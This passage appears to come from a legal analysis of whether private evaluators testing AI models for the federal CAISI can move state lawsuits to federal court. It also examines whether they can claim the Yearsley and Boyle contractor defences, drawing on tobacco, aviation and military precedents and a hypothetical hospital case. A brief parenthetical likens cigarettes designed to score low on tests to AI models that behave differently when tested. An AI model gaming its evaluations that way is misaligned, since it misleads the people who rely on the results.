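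Justice Jackson agreed with the result but would have kept an older, stricter test, under which the federal duties must have caused the conduct. Congress added the words "or relating to" in 2011, and she read the records of that amendment as showing that Congress meant only to let officials remove proceedings that demand documents or testimony before any lawsuit exists. Some lower courts had also kept requiring a causal link after 2011, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Widens Federal Officer Removal Path In Louisiana Coastal Case*.

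An evaluator hired by CAISI should pass either test. Choosing how many times to repeat a failed task is part of the work CAISI ordered, whereas Chevron's drilling was a separate business that supplied the work the government ordered. The evaluator also would not have tested the model for CAISI without the order, which meets Justice Jackson's causal test. The Court rejected Louisiana's argument that a company must have been acting under a federal officer in the conduct the plaintiffs challenge, because that reading would give the words "relating to" almost no effect. So for removal, though not necessarily for the merits, an evaluator need not show that an official chose five attempts over fifty.

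*Chevron* is much less helpful on "acting under". Nobody disputed that the company had acted under federal officers when it refined the fuel, and the Court assumed the point without deciding it. The Court also declined to address the federal defence or decide whether the companies in the related suits had a close enough link. The earlier cases therefore still govern which private parties count as the government's helpers, and most arguments about evaluators will depend on them.

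The Louisiana litigation also shows how much a change of court can matter. Plaquemines Parish won a $745 million judgment in a state trial in April 2025, and the Supreme Court's ruling could put it in doubt, according to the National Law Review's *Why Governor Landry and AG Murrill Should Halt Louisiana's Collapsing Coastal Erosion* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the suits. The July 2026 piece predicted that the companies would try to remove the other suits, which the parishes had filed thirteen years earlier, and that the parishes would resist. A testing nonprofit with a small budget might win the dispute over which court hears its case and still run out of money, and injured patients could wait years before a court considered whether the evaluator had been careless.

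### The cigarette laboratory

*Watson* involved tests that a federal agency had designed and supervised and that a private laboratory ran, which is close to what many AI evaluators do. Smokers in Arkansas sued Philip Morris for calling its cigarettes "light". They alleged that the company had designed the cigarettes to score low on a standard test while delivering more tar and nicotine to people who actually smoked them. In that test a machine took a two-second puff every minute until the cigarette had burned down to a set length. (People who worry that AI models behave differently under test will recognise the complaint.)

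Philip Morris said that it was acting under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC had run the tests in its own laboratory from 1967 until 1987, when it stopped to save money. The industry then took them over, using a laboratory that the tobacco companies financed. The laboratory followed the FTC's specifications and let the agency monitor it closely, and the FTC kept publishing the results and sending them to Congress. Philip Morris called this arrangement a delegation of the government's work.

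The justices assumed that these facts were true and ruled against the company without dissent. They found no sign that the FTC had given the industry legal authority to test on its behalf, and no contract, payment, employment or agency relationship. The company's best document was a 1987 letter in which the manufacturers' lawyer told an FTC official that oversight was unnecessary, but that the manufacturers would allow monitoring "in the spirit of cooperation". The Court observed that Congress and agencies do not usually delegate legal authority without saying so, and said that what it saw "sounds to us like regulation, not delegation".

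The laboratory was already running its own tests by the same method while the FTC was still testing, according to the Justice Department's brief in *Watson v. Philip Morris Cos.* It therefore did not take over from the FTC in the way the word "delegation" suggests. The industry had its own reasons for testing, and it continued when the FTC stopped in 1987.

An evaluator can therefore use a government method, under close government observation, and send its results to the government without "acting under" a federal officer. It needs a relationship with the government in which it took on the government's task. The Court contrasted Philip Morris with Dow Chemical, which had made Agent Orange for the military under contract. Such a contractor supplies something that the government needs and would arguably have had to produce itself. The Court did not decide when contractors in general may move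 a case to federal court, because the case did not involve one. The laboratory had not been sued either.

### The aircraft certifiers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough inspectors to check every aircraft design, so federal law lets it delegate testing and certification to qualified private people. Some of them are employees of the manufacturers, and these employees' position looks much like that of a licensed AI verifier. Appeals courts disagree about whether the people the FAA delegates to act under the agency.

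In *Magnin*, a French doctor died when the plane he was flying crashed in France in 1992. His estate's representative sued the engine's manufacturer, Teledyne, and one of its employees, J.B. Smith, in an Alabama state court. The FAA had designated Smith as its inspection representative at the factory, and the complaint alleged that he had signed a certificate of airworthiness for a defective engine. The Eleventh Circuit held that Smith had signed the certificate only as the FAA's agent, so the defendants could move the case to federal court.

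The move mattered to the estate because, once in federal court, the defendants persuaded the judge to dismiss the case in favor of a suit in France, where there would be no jury and no lawyer working for a share of the winnings.

The Seventh Circuit reached the opposite result in *Zhang Bin v. Boeing Company* (2015), usually cited as *Lu Junhong v. Boeing*. A Boeing 777 hit the seawall at San Francisco's airport in 2013, and some passengers sued Boeing in Illinois, alleging that the plane's automatic throttle, autopilot and low-speed warnings contributed to the pilots' mistakes. Boeing argued that it acted under the FAA because it had authority to certify those systems.

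Judge Easterbrook compared Boeing to a taxpayer, who also has to interpret complicated rules and sign a statement that he has followed them. Boeing could certify that its aircraft met the FAA's rules but could not write the rules, and the FAA or a court could still review its certification. If the FAA had given Boeing the power to issue a conclusive certificate, the case "would come closer" to what *Watson* might allow. The court declared *Magnin* inconsistent with *Watson* and warned that Boeing and companies in its position would risk penalties if they tried this kind of removal again.

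The outcomes can be reconciled because the plaintiffs made different complaints. In *Magnin* the estate complained about the certificate itself, and one defendant was the individual who had signed it as the FAA's designee. The passengers in *Lu Junhong* complained about how Boeing had built the aircraft, and Boeing's authority to certify it was background. A trial court in Alabama, which had to follow *Magnin*, read it narrowly in this way. In *Swanstrom v. Teledyne* (2008) it refused to let a manufacturer move its case to federal court merely because it had FAA-authorised agents on its staff, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2016).

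The reasoning is harder to reconcile because the Seventh Circuit rejected *Magnin* rather than distinguishing it. The difference between the complaints is also less useful after *Chevron*, because a suit about a badly designed throttle might well relate to the throttle's certification. The disagreement is now about whether a certifier acts under the FAA at all.

In *Mary Riggs v. Airbus Helicopters, Inc* (2019), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, reached the same result as *Lu Junhong*, but for partly different reasons. A tourist had died in a helicopter crash at the Grand Canyon, and his family said the fuel tank could not survive even a moderate impact. Airbus had FAA authority to approve changes to certified designs. Two of the three judges held that Airbus was merely complying with regulations. They pointed to the detailed manual that Airbus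 had to follow and the FAA's power to undo Airbus's decisions, and declined to adopt Judge Easterbrook's distinction between making rules and certifying compliance with them.

That part of the reasoning is unconvincing. An agency that closely controls its agents writes them manuals and overrules them, and in *Watson* the Court had described "acting under" as a matter of control. The judges' contrast with *Goncalves* (2017) is more useful. In that case, the same court let a private health insurer remove a dispute over its claim to part of a patient's settlement with a hospital. The insurer had a contract with the federal personnel office, earned a negotiated fee, and was pursuing reimbursement that the office would otherwise have had to seek itself.

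Judge O'Scannlain, who dissented in *Riggs*, thought that Airbus had two roles. As a manufacturer it had to obey the FAA's rules, but when it issued a certificate it used the FAA's own power to approve the design. He pointed out that Airbus could also issue certificates to other companies, which a taxpayer signing his own return cannot do. He also quoted the government's brief in *Watson*, in which the Solicitor General had agreed with *Magnin* that a private inspector acts under the FAA. The majority answered that the power to certify others made no difference.

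The Supreme Court later declined to hear Airbus's appeal (Mondaq, *The Supreme Court Will Not Hear Airbus Helicopters, Inc.'s Argument*), which left the courts divided. The Eleventh Circuit was still citing *Magnin* in 2024.

### How the four arrangements fare

A contracted evaluator has the best case for removal. CAISI runs evaluations with its own staff, so a firm it pays to run one is doing work that officials would otherwise do, much as the insurer in *Goncalves* was. A plaintiff might cite *Riggs* to argue that an evaluator following a CAISI protocol is only complying with federal directions. But Airbus, the defendant in *Riggs*, was subject to the FAA's rules because it made helicopters. A testing firm has no regulatory duty to follow CAISI's protocol and follows it only because it agreed to do the agency's work.

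Analygence's order to write cyber tasks for NIST would probably qualify, as would an order under the agreement with the five chemical and biological evaluators. The confusion over who directs CAISI matters less for removal than it might on the merits, because the court in *Magnin* did not require the defendants to name an individual official. It was clear that designees act under the head of the agency.

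The unpaid arrangements are less certain. If OpenMined ran a test under its research agreement because CAISI asked it to, that would probably be enough, since the court in the chauffeur's case relied on his orders, not his wages. If both sides were pursuing their own research, OpenMined would look more like a collaborator than a subordinate. Membership in NIST's consortium would not be enough.

Whether Scale AI could move a lawsuit to federal court would depend on which test the lawsuit was about. When a developer brings it a model and keeps the results from CAISI, Scale has helped only the developer. Scale might cite *Chevron* and argue that the private test relates to its federal work because it uses the same benchmarks. That argument is weak because Chevron's crude oil ended up in the military's fuel, while the private result never reaches CAISI.

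When CAISI's own staff test a model that a developer has brought to them, removal is hardly an issue, because the United States replaces the employees as defendant and the case belongs in federal court. The developer might try to remove a suit against itself by arguing that it helped CAISI by handing over the model. But a company that submits to testing is not usually helping the tester carry out its duties in the sense *Watson* requires. In any case, the patients would be suing over the model's release, a commercial decision that CAISI had no power to make or prevent.

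An auditor working under a state audit law such as Illinois's SB 315 clearly cannot use the federal officer removal statute. The statute covers officers of the United States and people acting under them, and the auditor does not act under a federal officer, even if it borrows its tests from NIST. Judges in the Seventh Circuit, which includes Illinois, have also warned defendants about frivolous removals. The auditor could still move the case to federal court if neither it nor any co-defendant came from the same state as any plaintiff.

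For the same reason, private arrangements such as METR's access to Anthropic do not support removal to federal court. Audits under the White House Accord, which resembles the tobacco manufacturers' letter to the FTC, would not either.

The law is unsettled on whether a verifier could move a state lawsuit to federal court if a federal agency licenses it but the developer chooses and pays it. The patients would say that this is *Watson* again, with the AI industry financing a laboratory that a federal agency oversees. They could add that a licence permits a firm to do business but does not instruct it to do the government's work. In *Martin v. Petersen Health Operations* (2022), a case about a nursing home during the pandemic, the Seventh Circuit repeated that private firms remain private even when federal rules control much of what they do.

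But the verifier has better arguments than Philip Morris had. It examines someone else's product, so the comparison with a taxpayer's return does not fit it well. Its verdict might also have legal consequences, such as protecting the developer from lawsuits. If courts had to accept that verdict, it would resemble the conclusive certificate that Judge Easterbrook thought might change the answer. The argument would be weaker in the Seventh Circuit, and probably in the Ninth, if the agency could reverse the verdict at will.

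Much would depend on how Congress worded the law. If it wrote that verifiers exercise the agency's authority on its behalf, they would have the express delegation that was missing in *Watson*. That might still not be enough in the Ninth Circuit, where Airbus lost even though the aviation statute uses the word "delegate". If Congress wrote only that the agency may license qualified verifiers, the patients would probably keep their case in state court everywhere except perhaps in the Eleventh Circuit. Whether the trial took place in state or federal court could then depend on the hospital's location, unless Congress settled the matter directly, as the FRONTIER Act would with its own rule on courts.

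### The hospital case

In all three versions of the facts, the evaluator would very likely count as acting under CAISI, because CAISI engaged it, supplied the protocol and set the threshold. After *Chevron*, the suit would also relate to that work in each version, because the patients are challenging the evaluation itself. The versions differ in how plausible the evaluator's federal defence is.

If the evaluator ran every test as CAISI wrote it, its Yearsley defence is more than plausible, and the case should stay in federal court whether or not the defence succeeds.

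If the evaluator itself chose to use five tries and basic tools, it needs some basis for saying that CAISI authorised the choice. At this stage, it would probably be enough that a CAISI official approved its test plan or that the order left such details to its professional judgment. Otherwise, the evaluator could show an obvious connection to federal work and still have the case sent back to state court, because *Chevron* loosened the connection that a defendant must show but did not change the defence requirement.

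The claim over the skipped test is the hardest to move to federal court, because the evaluator can hardly say that CAISI authorised it to leave out an exercise that the protocol required. But under *Magnin* and the older Supreme Court cases behind it, both sides can argue in federal court about whether a defendant departed from his official duties. If the evaluator can plausibly argue that the simulated intrusion was optional, or that an official agreed to drop it, the federal judge would probably keep the case. If its own emails show that it ran out of time and told nobody, it has no federal defence, and the judge should send the case back.

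The patients' lawyers can affect whether the case can be removed by how they write the complaint. In *Magnin* the estate's lawyer said on appeal that he had mentioned Smith's FAA role only as background, but the judges held him to the complaint as it stood when the defendants removed the case. Lawyers who want to stay in state court therefore have reason to allege from the start that the evaluator broke CAISI's protocol, and to leave out any criticism of the protocol itself. They would lose little by doing this in the version where the evaluator skipped a test. If the evaluator had followed the protocol, leaving out that criticism would leave them with no case, because their only claim is that the protocol was flawed.

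## The defence that the government authorised the work

Whichever court hears the hospital case, the obvious defence for an evaluator that ran CAISI's own protocol is Yearsley. Under that rule, a contractor is not liable for doing what the government told it to do, provided the government had the power to give the instruction. In 2016 and again in 2026, the Supreme Court refused to treat the defence as extending the government's own immunity to contractors.

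### Dikes on the Missouri

The federal government hired the W. A. Ross Construction Company to shift the Missouri River's channel and make it easier to navigate. The company built two dikes upstream of the Yearsley family's land in Nebraska and one opposite it, and the redirected current carried off part of the land. The family sued in state court, and the company moved the case to federal court, where the family won at trial but lost on appeal.

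The Supreme Court also ruled for the company in *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). Chief Justice Hughes wrote that courts had held government agents liable for injuries either because the agent exceeded its authority or because that authority "was not validly conferred". Neither was true of the company, because Congress had the constitutional power to approve the river work and had done so in a 1927 act, and the company had followed its instructions. The family never disputed that the government had authorised and directed all of the work. An evaluator can't expect the hospital's patients to concede the same.

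There was evidence that the company had sped up the erosion by using its steamboats' paddle wheels to strengthen the current, apparently to keep a channel open past the end of a dike. The judges did not treat the paddling as a separate wrong, because it had only hastened "the inevitable". So a contractor may have some freedom to choose how it carries out an instruction, at least where its choice makes no difference to the outcome.

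The opinion also relied on the owners' right to compensation from the government, which they could claim in the Court of Claims if washing away their land amounted to taking it for public use. The patients probably have no such claim. Their lawyer could argue that the defence should not apply where the victim would otherwise get nothing, but that argument would probably fail. Hughes added that nobody had suggested, or had any basis for suggesting, that the company would be liable if there had been no taking. Without a taking, the owners might have recovered nothing from anyone. The 2026 ruling does not make compensation a condition of the defence either.

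### The Navy's text messages

The facts of the Supreme Court's *Campbell-Ewald Company v. Gomez* (2016) are closer to modern contracting. The Navy hired the advertising agency Campbell-Ewald to run a recruiting campaign. The agency proposed sending text messages to young adults, and the Navy agreed on condition that the messages went only to people who had opted in to such marketing. In May 2006 a subcontractor, Mindmatics, sent the Navy's message to more than 100,000 phones. One belonged to Jose Gomez, who was nearly 40 and said he had never consented. He sued Campbell-Ewald under a federal statute that allows $500 for each unlawful message, and up to $1,500 if the sender acted knowingly.

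Nobody could sue the Navy under that statute, and the agency argued that it shared the Navy's immunity. Justice Ginsburg, writing for the Court, rejected the idea that private firms acquire the government's immunity by working for it. A contractor that violates "both federal law and the Government's explicit instructions" is not immune from suits by the people it harms.

It did not matter that the agency had thought of the campaign, but evidence that it had broken the Navy's condition counted against it. An evaluator that designs its own test plan can therefore still say that the government authorised the work, provided CAISI approves the plan and the evaluator follows it as approved. The agency also could not avoid liability merely because a subcontractor had sent the messages. An evaluator that hires another firm to run some of the tests should expect the same treatment.

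There was also evidence that the Navy had stressed the need for a clean recipient list and had relied on the agency's word that it was one. Technical contractors may face the same problem, because their clients often approve things on the contractor's recommendation. If CAISI accepts five attempts per task because the evaluator said five was enough, a court may find that the approval rested on the evaluator's judgment.

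The ruling helped contractors in one respect. According to Inside Government Contracts (2016), it means the defence can protect any government contractor, including those whose work has nothing to do with public works. The defence can therefore cover software testing as well as dike building.

### *GEO Group v. Menocal*

In *GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal* (2026), the Supreme Court settled what kind of protection the defence gives. GEO runs a detention facility in Aurora, Colorado, under a contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Alejandro Menocal, who was held there in 2014, sued on behalf of the detainees. Detainees who refused to clean could be punished with up to 72 hours in solitary confinement, and Menocal alleged that this broke a federal ban on forced labour. He also alleged that GEO was unjustly enriched under Colorado law by paying detainees a dollar a day. The suit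 covers two groups of detainees, about 60,000 people in total, according to Bloomberg Government's *Justices Nix Fast Appeal in GEO $1-Per-Day Forced Labor Case* (2026).

GEO said that ICE had authorised and directed both policies through the contract. The trial judge found no instruction in the contract to adopt them. The judge wrote that GEO had developed the policies independently and "far exceeded its contractual obligations". GEO appealed at once, but the appeals court held that it did not yet have the power to hear the appeal.

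Parties in federal court normally can't appeal until the trial court has finished. The collateral-order doctrine allows an earlier appeal if the order finally settles a disputed question, the question is important and completely separate from the merits, and an appeal at the end would come too late to help. Justice Kagan's opinion for the Court relied on the last condition. A defendant with a right not to stand trial loses it once the trial happens, even if they win, but an appeals court can still protect a right to be found not liable by reversing the verdict.

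Kagan had to decide which of these rights *Yearsley* gives. Like the Department of Justice, she reasoned that an immunity protects people whether or not they obeyed the law. A contractor that relies on *Yearsley* claims that it acted lawfully, because it had lawful authority and stayed within it. The protection stops where the conduct may have become unlawful. Kagan also cited older cases in which the Court had refused to let government agents claim the sovereign's immunity. In one of them, from 1911, a state's agent that had flooded someone's land could not claim the state's immunity, but it could defend itself by showing that it had lawful authority.

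GEO's best textual evidence was a 1943 decision, *Brady v. Roosevelt Steamship Co.*, which said that contractors obtain "certain immunity". Kagan dismissed this as loose wording. In a brief remark in a footnote, she explained that *Yearsley* had not helped the defendant in *Brady* because the suit alleged negligence, which was outside what the government had authorised. The patients in the hospital case also allege negligence, so this remark may matter more to evaluators than anything else in the opinion.

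Six justices joined all of Kagan's opinion. Justice Thomas agreed that *Yearsley* is a defence to liability but would not have applied the collateral-order test. He thought judges should stop adding exceptions to the final-judgment rule, because Congress has given the Court a rulemaking process for that.

Justice Alito also agreed with the result, but he thought Kagan's test was too simple. He would ask whether making the defendant wait would endanger an important public interest. His main counterexample was qualified immunity, which protects people doing government work who did not violate a clearly established right. A defendant who claims it can appeal early, even though the claim often depends on whether he broke the law. Until 2009, courts had to answer that question first. Alito also pointed to defences that have nothing to do with whether the defendant committed the crime but do not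 allow an early appeal, such as the right not to face a vindictive prosecution.

Kagan's reply on qualified immunity, in a footnote, is persuasive. Qualified immunity protects an official who broke the law, so long as the law was not clearly established at the time. A court may consider whether the conduct was legal, but the official can lose on that question and still be immune, whereas a contractor whose conduct was unlawful loses the *Yearsley* defence. To rebut her, Alito needed an example of an immunity that protects only lawful conduct, and he did not give one. His examples of defences that apply regardless of legality but do not allow an early appeal are weaker objections, because Kagan had acknowledged such defences in another footnote. They show that applying regardless of legality is not enough to make a defence an immunity, and she had not claimed that it was.

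Alito is more persuasive on why this matters. He accepted that contractors must wait to appeal partly because they can already claim qualified immunity, which protects more conduct and allows an early appeal. He conceded that the Court has never decided whether corporations can claim it, and that if they never could, the case for early *Yearsley* appeals would be stronger. AI evaluators are nearly all companies or nonprofits. In addition, qualified immunity is a defence to claims that a defendant violated someone's federal rights, whereas the patients are suing for ordinary negligence under state law. It is therefore mostly unavailable to evaluators, but that makes no difference under Kagan's test.

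### Waiting for the end of the case

The appeals courts had split five to three against allowing early appeals, the question the Supreme Court agreed to decide in *The GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal* (2025). In the three circuits that allowed them, an evaluator whose defence failed could have appealed immediately. Under the rule, it must now wait until the trial court has finished, as contractors in the other five circuits already had to.

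GEO raised its defence at the summary-judgment stage in 2020, lost on that defence in 2022, and spent more than three years on an appeal that ended with the case returning to the trial court. It can still appeal on the *Yearsley* point if it loses the case.

A separate statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1292(b), provides a narrow exception. It lets a trial judge certify an unusually difficult and important order for immediate appeal, which the appeals court can then choose to hear. GEO's judge saw no reason to certify the order in its case. An evaluator might have a better chance of certification if both sides agreed on what CAISI had told it and disagreed only about the law, since courts have never decided how *Yearsley* applies to a safety test. Certification is unlikely if the dispute is over what an official said on the telephone.

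The defence can still end a case early. Campbell-Ewald persuaded its trial judge to consider the defence after limited disclosure of evidence, before the rest of the case, and won at that stage, although the appeals court later reversed. An evaluator can ask its judge to do the same. A judge is less likely to dismiss the case on the complaint alone, because a complaint usually does not show what the government instructed.

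### The firm that checked backgrounds

The nearest precedent for an evaluator that leaks a developer's secrets is the D.C. Circuit's decision in the background-check case that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited as a warning. In 2014 hackers broke into databases at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, and took about 21.5 million background-investigation records. They allegedly got in with login credentials stolen from KeyPoint Government Solutions, the company that did most of OPM's background-check fieldwork. Victims sued both OPM and KeyPoint. The trial judge dismissed the claims against KeyPoint, partly because she thought it shared OPM's immunity.

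The appeals court reversed that ruling in *In re U.S. Office of Personnel Management Data Security Breach Litigation* (2019). KeyPoint clearly worked for OPM, but to use the defence it also had to point to a contract term or some other direction from OPM that authorised "the very gaps in security protections" over which people were suing. KeyPoint did not argue that OPM had told it to leave its credentials unprotected. Its position was weaker still because it had not put its contract in the court record.

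Federal rules weighed against KeyPoint's defence because they required OPM to hold the firm to the data-protection standards of the Privacy Act, the statute that governs agencies' records about individuals. The victims said KeyPoint had fallen short of those standards, for example by failing to encrypt data and monitor its systems.

The court also reasoned that the Privacy Act waives the government's immunity, so OPM had none for KeyPoint to "derive". That argument is hard to defend after *GEO*, under which contractors do not derive immunity from anyone. In *Yearsley*, the owners could sue the government even though the contractor was not liable. A contractor that followed valid instructions should win whether or not anyone can sue the agency. The rest of the court's reasoning survives, and *GEO* strengthens it, because both courts looked for an instruction covering the conduct in dispute.

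Suppose CAISI hires an evaluator, and the developer gives the evaluator the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy of the model). Thieves then use an employee's stolen password to take the weights from the evaluator's server, and the developer sues. The evaluator's contract shows that CAISI wanted the model tested, and perhaps that it wanted the evaluator to hold the weights, but not that it wanted them kept on a server that one password could open. On the reasoning of the KeyPoint case, the evaluator loses the defence, and a security clause in its contract would weaken its position further. The same reasoning applies to a researcher who describes the developer's unpublished training methods at a conference.

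The result could change if CAISI had ordered the evaluator to keep the weights on a particular government platform and the thieves had got in through a flaw in that platform, because the developer would then be complaining about something the government directed. If CAISI had told the evaluator to pass the developer's secrets to another agency, the dispute would be about whether CAISI could lawfully give that order. A federal criminal statute forbids government employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority, and an official can hardly authorise a contractor to do what the official may not.

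KeyPoint also cited cases on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, to support its claim to immunity. The court refused to consider them because KeyPoint had not made a separate preemption argument on appeal. An evaluator that wants to use both the *Yearsley* defence and the *Boyle* defence, which is based on preemption, has to argue each one from the start. The Supreme Court revised the preemption rules in 2026 in *Hencely v. Fluor*.

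### The hospital case

The evaluator's defence is strongest when it followed the protocol exactly, as it did in applying the one-hour limit that CAISI wrote. The evaluator should have little trouble showing that CAISI had valid authority. No statute establishes the center, but NIST's governing statute lets NIST develop measurement methods and make contracts for that purpose. The patients would have a better argument if the protocol broke a binding federal rule, because an official cannot authorise a breach of one. However, there appears to be no federal rule on how long a cyber test must last.

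The patients would quote Kagan's statement that *Yearsley* never shields unlawful conduct. Careless testing breaks state negligence law, they would say, so CAISI could not lawfully order it. That reading would make the defence worthless, because everybody who sues a contractor says that it broke some law. The better reading is that valid federal authority makes the conduct lawful, and state law has to yield. Alito said something close to this when he traced the defence to the government's power to make law. The patients' argument still has some force, because Kagan stressed that the government itself had the right to flood the Yearsleys' land, and a right to test carelessly is harder to find. *Brady* helps them less, because its defendant had allegedly been careless in ways the government had not authorised, whereas here the fault is in the government's instruction. The evaluator would probably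 win, but an appeals court would be making new law.

The evaluator could still lose this defence by going beyond the protocol in its report. If CAISI asked only for a score and the evaluator added that the model was safe to release, CAISI would not have authorised that statement.

The defence is much weaker where the protocol was silent and the evaluator chose five attempts and basic tools. GEO's contract did not forbid its labour policies, but the trial judge still rejected the defence because the contract did not require them. The evaluator might cite the paddle wheels, but they only hastened what the dikes were going to do anyway, whereas more attempts or better tools would have put the model over the threshold.

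A clause leaving such details to the evaluator's professional judgment may have been enough to keep the case in federal court, but it adds little to the defence on the merits. An agency that asks for professional judgment has authorised only reasonable choices, so the court must still decide whether five attempts was reasonable, which is the question the evaluator wanted to avoid. An official's approval of the figure itself would help, especially if the evaluator had told the official what five attempts might miss.

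The evaluator that skipped the simulated intrusion has no defence under *Yearsley* unless someone with the power to change the protocol agreed to the omission. Even then, the defence would not cover reporting a result below the threshold without mentioning the skipped test, unless CAISI had authorised that as well.

### What to keep

The defendant has to show that the defence applies, so an evaluator's chances depend heavily on its records. The evaluator needs the signed order, every later change to it, and the version of the protocol in force on the day of the test. Agencies revise protocols, so the latest version may not show what the agency had authorised at the time. The evaluator also needs logs showing that each test ran as written, including the time limits, the number of attempts and the tools.

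The defence is weakest when the instructions were given in conversation. Under federal procurement rules, only a contracting officer acting within their authority can change a contract, and a technical adviser at CAISI usually isn't one. Because officials report informally to the White House, an evaluator may well receive instructions from someone with no authority over its contract. It should reply in writing with its understanding of the instructions and ask the contracting officer to confirm them. A waiver signed before the report goes out is good evidence, but one written after the hospital shut down will look like a favour.

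The file should also include what the evaluator told CAISI about the protocol's weaknesses, and any instructions about storing the model. Subcontractors need to keep the same records, because their departures from the protocol may count as the evaluator's own.

Some of this evidence may be classified. A firm working within the NSA's classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities could have written instructions for every step and still be unable to show any of them to a judge. KeyPoint hurt its defence by leaving its contract out of the record. An evaluator doing classified work should settle in its contract, before the first test, how it may use the protocol to defend itself and whether the government will help it do so.

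## Why testing a model differs from building to a specification

An evaluator whose Yearsley defence looks doubtful can also raise the Boyle defence by arguing that the patients' state-law claim conflicts with a choice the federal government made. The Supreme Court created this defence in a case about a military helicopter, and a test report differs from a helicopter in ways that mostly weaken the evaluator's defence.

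### The escape hatch

David Boyle, a Marine copilot, survived the impact when his helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia Beach during a training exercise in 1983, but he could not get out and drowned. The escape hatch opened outward, so the water pressure held it shut, and equipment got in the way of the handle. His father sued the manufacturer, the Sikorsky division of United Technologies, and a jury awarded him $725,000 under Virginia law.

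No statute protected Sikorsky. In the Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), Justice Scalia wrote for five justices that judges may displace state law without a statute in a few areas of "uniquely federal interests", including liability under federal purchasing contracts. He reasoned that if contractors had to pay for injuries caused by designs the government wanted, they would refuse the work or raise their prices.

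A federal interest was not enough by itself. State law also had to conflict significantly with federal policy, and Scalia gave two examples where it would not. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies its cooling capacity but not how to build it, state law can still require a safety feature, because the manufacturer can add the feature and fulfil the contract. If a purchasing officer orders stock helicopters by model number and their hatches happen to open outward, there is also no significant conflict, because the government had no policy on how the hatches should open.

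Scalia found the conflict in the discretionary-function exception, which stops people from suing the government over its policy choices. Designing a military aircraft means trading safety against combat effectiveness, and a jury that held the contractor liable would be second-guessing that trade. The contractor would then pass the cost to the government. He therefore set three conditions for the defence: the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers it knew about and the government did not. The first two show that an official considered the feature. Without the third, a contractor would be safer keeping quiet about a danger than reporting it.

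The lawyers for Boyle's father wanted a rule that would have made the defence harder to use for contractors who had helped with the design. Scalia rejected it because an official can make a real policy judgment about a design that someone else drew up. So CAISI's approval of an evaluator's own plan can be enough, as it can be under the Yearsley defence.

Justice Brennan, dissenting, thought the government's approval of a design might be "no more than a rubber stamp" from an officer who had not noticed the defect or lacked the expertise to find it. The Fifth Circuit took up this concern in *Trevino v. General Dynamics* (1989), a case about Navy divers who died in a submarine's diving chamber, and required officials to have actually reviewed the design. An evaluator's immunity may therefore depend on whether CAISI officials reviewed its testing plan.

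Brennan also complained that the defence would cover any made-to-order gadget, including the Postal Service's mail cars. Appeals courts have disagreed about whether it extends to civilian products. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, limited it to military equipment in 1990, but in 1993 the Third Circuit applied it to an ambulance built for a civilian agency. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which is also a civilian agency, so an evaluator sued in California could lose the defence before the court considered its protocol.

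### The helicopter inspectors

The Eleventh Circuit took the first big step from building things to checking them in *Hudgens v. Bell Helicopters/Textron* (2003). Two Army pilots were badly injured in Alabama in 1999 when their helicopter's tail fin came off because a metal support inside it had cracked. DynCorp maintained the helicopter under a contract that required it to decide whether each aircraft was fit to fly, using inspections the Army prescribed. The daily checklist alone had more than 130 items, and the repair manual was over 1,000 pages long.

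In 1997 the Federal Aviation Administration had told civilian operators to modify the part and then check it with a bright light and a magnifying glass at least every eight flight hours. The manufacturer issued its own warning a year later. The Army's engineers read both and decided against the extra checks, partly because their helicopters had not done the heavy lifting that caused the cracks. DynCorp's mechanics kept inspecting the part with a flashlight and a mirror. After the crash the Army adopted stricter checks, and X-rays found cracks in four of the seven other helicopters in the fleet.

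The judges applied the Boyle defence to maintenance work, rejecting the pilots' argument that it covers only goods. They reasoned that an official who writes a maintenance procedure uses the same discretion as one who approves a design. They reworded the three conditions to fit: the government had to approve reasonably precise procedures, and the contractor had to follow them and warn of dangers in relying on them. The Army had deliberately left out the extra checks, so its instructions included not doing them.

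The remaining dispute was whether a mechanic who did the prescribed inspection properly would have seen the crack. DynCorp won because X-rays had been needed to find the cracks in the other helicopters, and the pilots had no admissible evidence that this one was visible. Only Judge Barkett signed that part of the opinion, although her two colleagues agreed with the result. An evaluator might have a harder time winning this way. Nobody could inspect the broken fin again in its original state, but if the developer has kept the model, the patients' experts can run CAISI's protocol on it and see whether they get the evaluator's score.

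### The bombing at Bagram

On Veterans Day 2016, a Taliban operative named Ahmad Nayeb walked toward a five-kilometre race at Bagram Airfield, a US base in Afghanistan. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old Army specialist, tried to question him, and Nayeb set off a suicide vest. The explosion killed five people, wounded 17, and left Hencely permanently disabled. The Army concluded that Hencely had probably prevented a much greater tragedy.

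Nayeb worked on the base for a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor. The Army wanted its contractors to hire as many Afghans as possible to help the local economy. It had cleared Nayeb although it knew of his past involvement with the Taliban. Army rules required Fluor to escort him everywhere except at his work site. According to the Army's investigation, Fluor's supervisors were unsure who was responsible for him, and he built the bomb with borrowed tools that he did not need for his job. On the day of the attack he was missing for nearly an hour.

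Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. The Fourth Circuit ruled that federal law barred the claim because Fluor was working under military command in a war, whether or not it had obeyed the military's instructions. Six Supreme Court justices disagreed in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*, decided on 22 April 2026. Justice Thomas wrote that the Boyle defence protects a contractor when the government told it to do what it is being sued for. The Army had told Fluor to hire Afghans, but it had not told Fluor to leave Nayeb unsupervised or let him take tools to build a bomb, and it had required escorts. Thomas compared the contract to Scalia's air conditioner example, because Fluor could have obeyed both the Army and South Carolina law.

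The majority also rejected the Trump administration's argument for broader protection, which would have covered everything a contractor did in combat activities within the scope of its contract. Thomas added that states may generally regulate federal contractors as they do other companies unless Congress provides otherwise, as it has for firms that carried out atomic weapons tests.

Justice Alito, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh, would have blocked the suit because the Constitution gives the power to wage war to the federal government alone. Fluor planned to blame the Army for clearing Nayeb, so a jury might judge a wartime policy. Officers might have to testify, and the lawyers might ask for secret documents. Alito also feared that contractors would weigh military orders against what a jury might decide years later.

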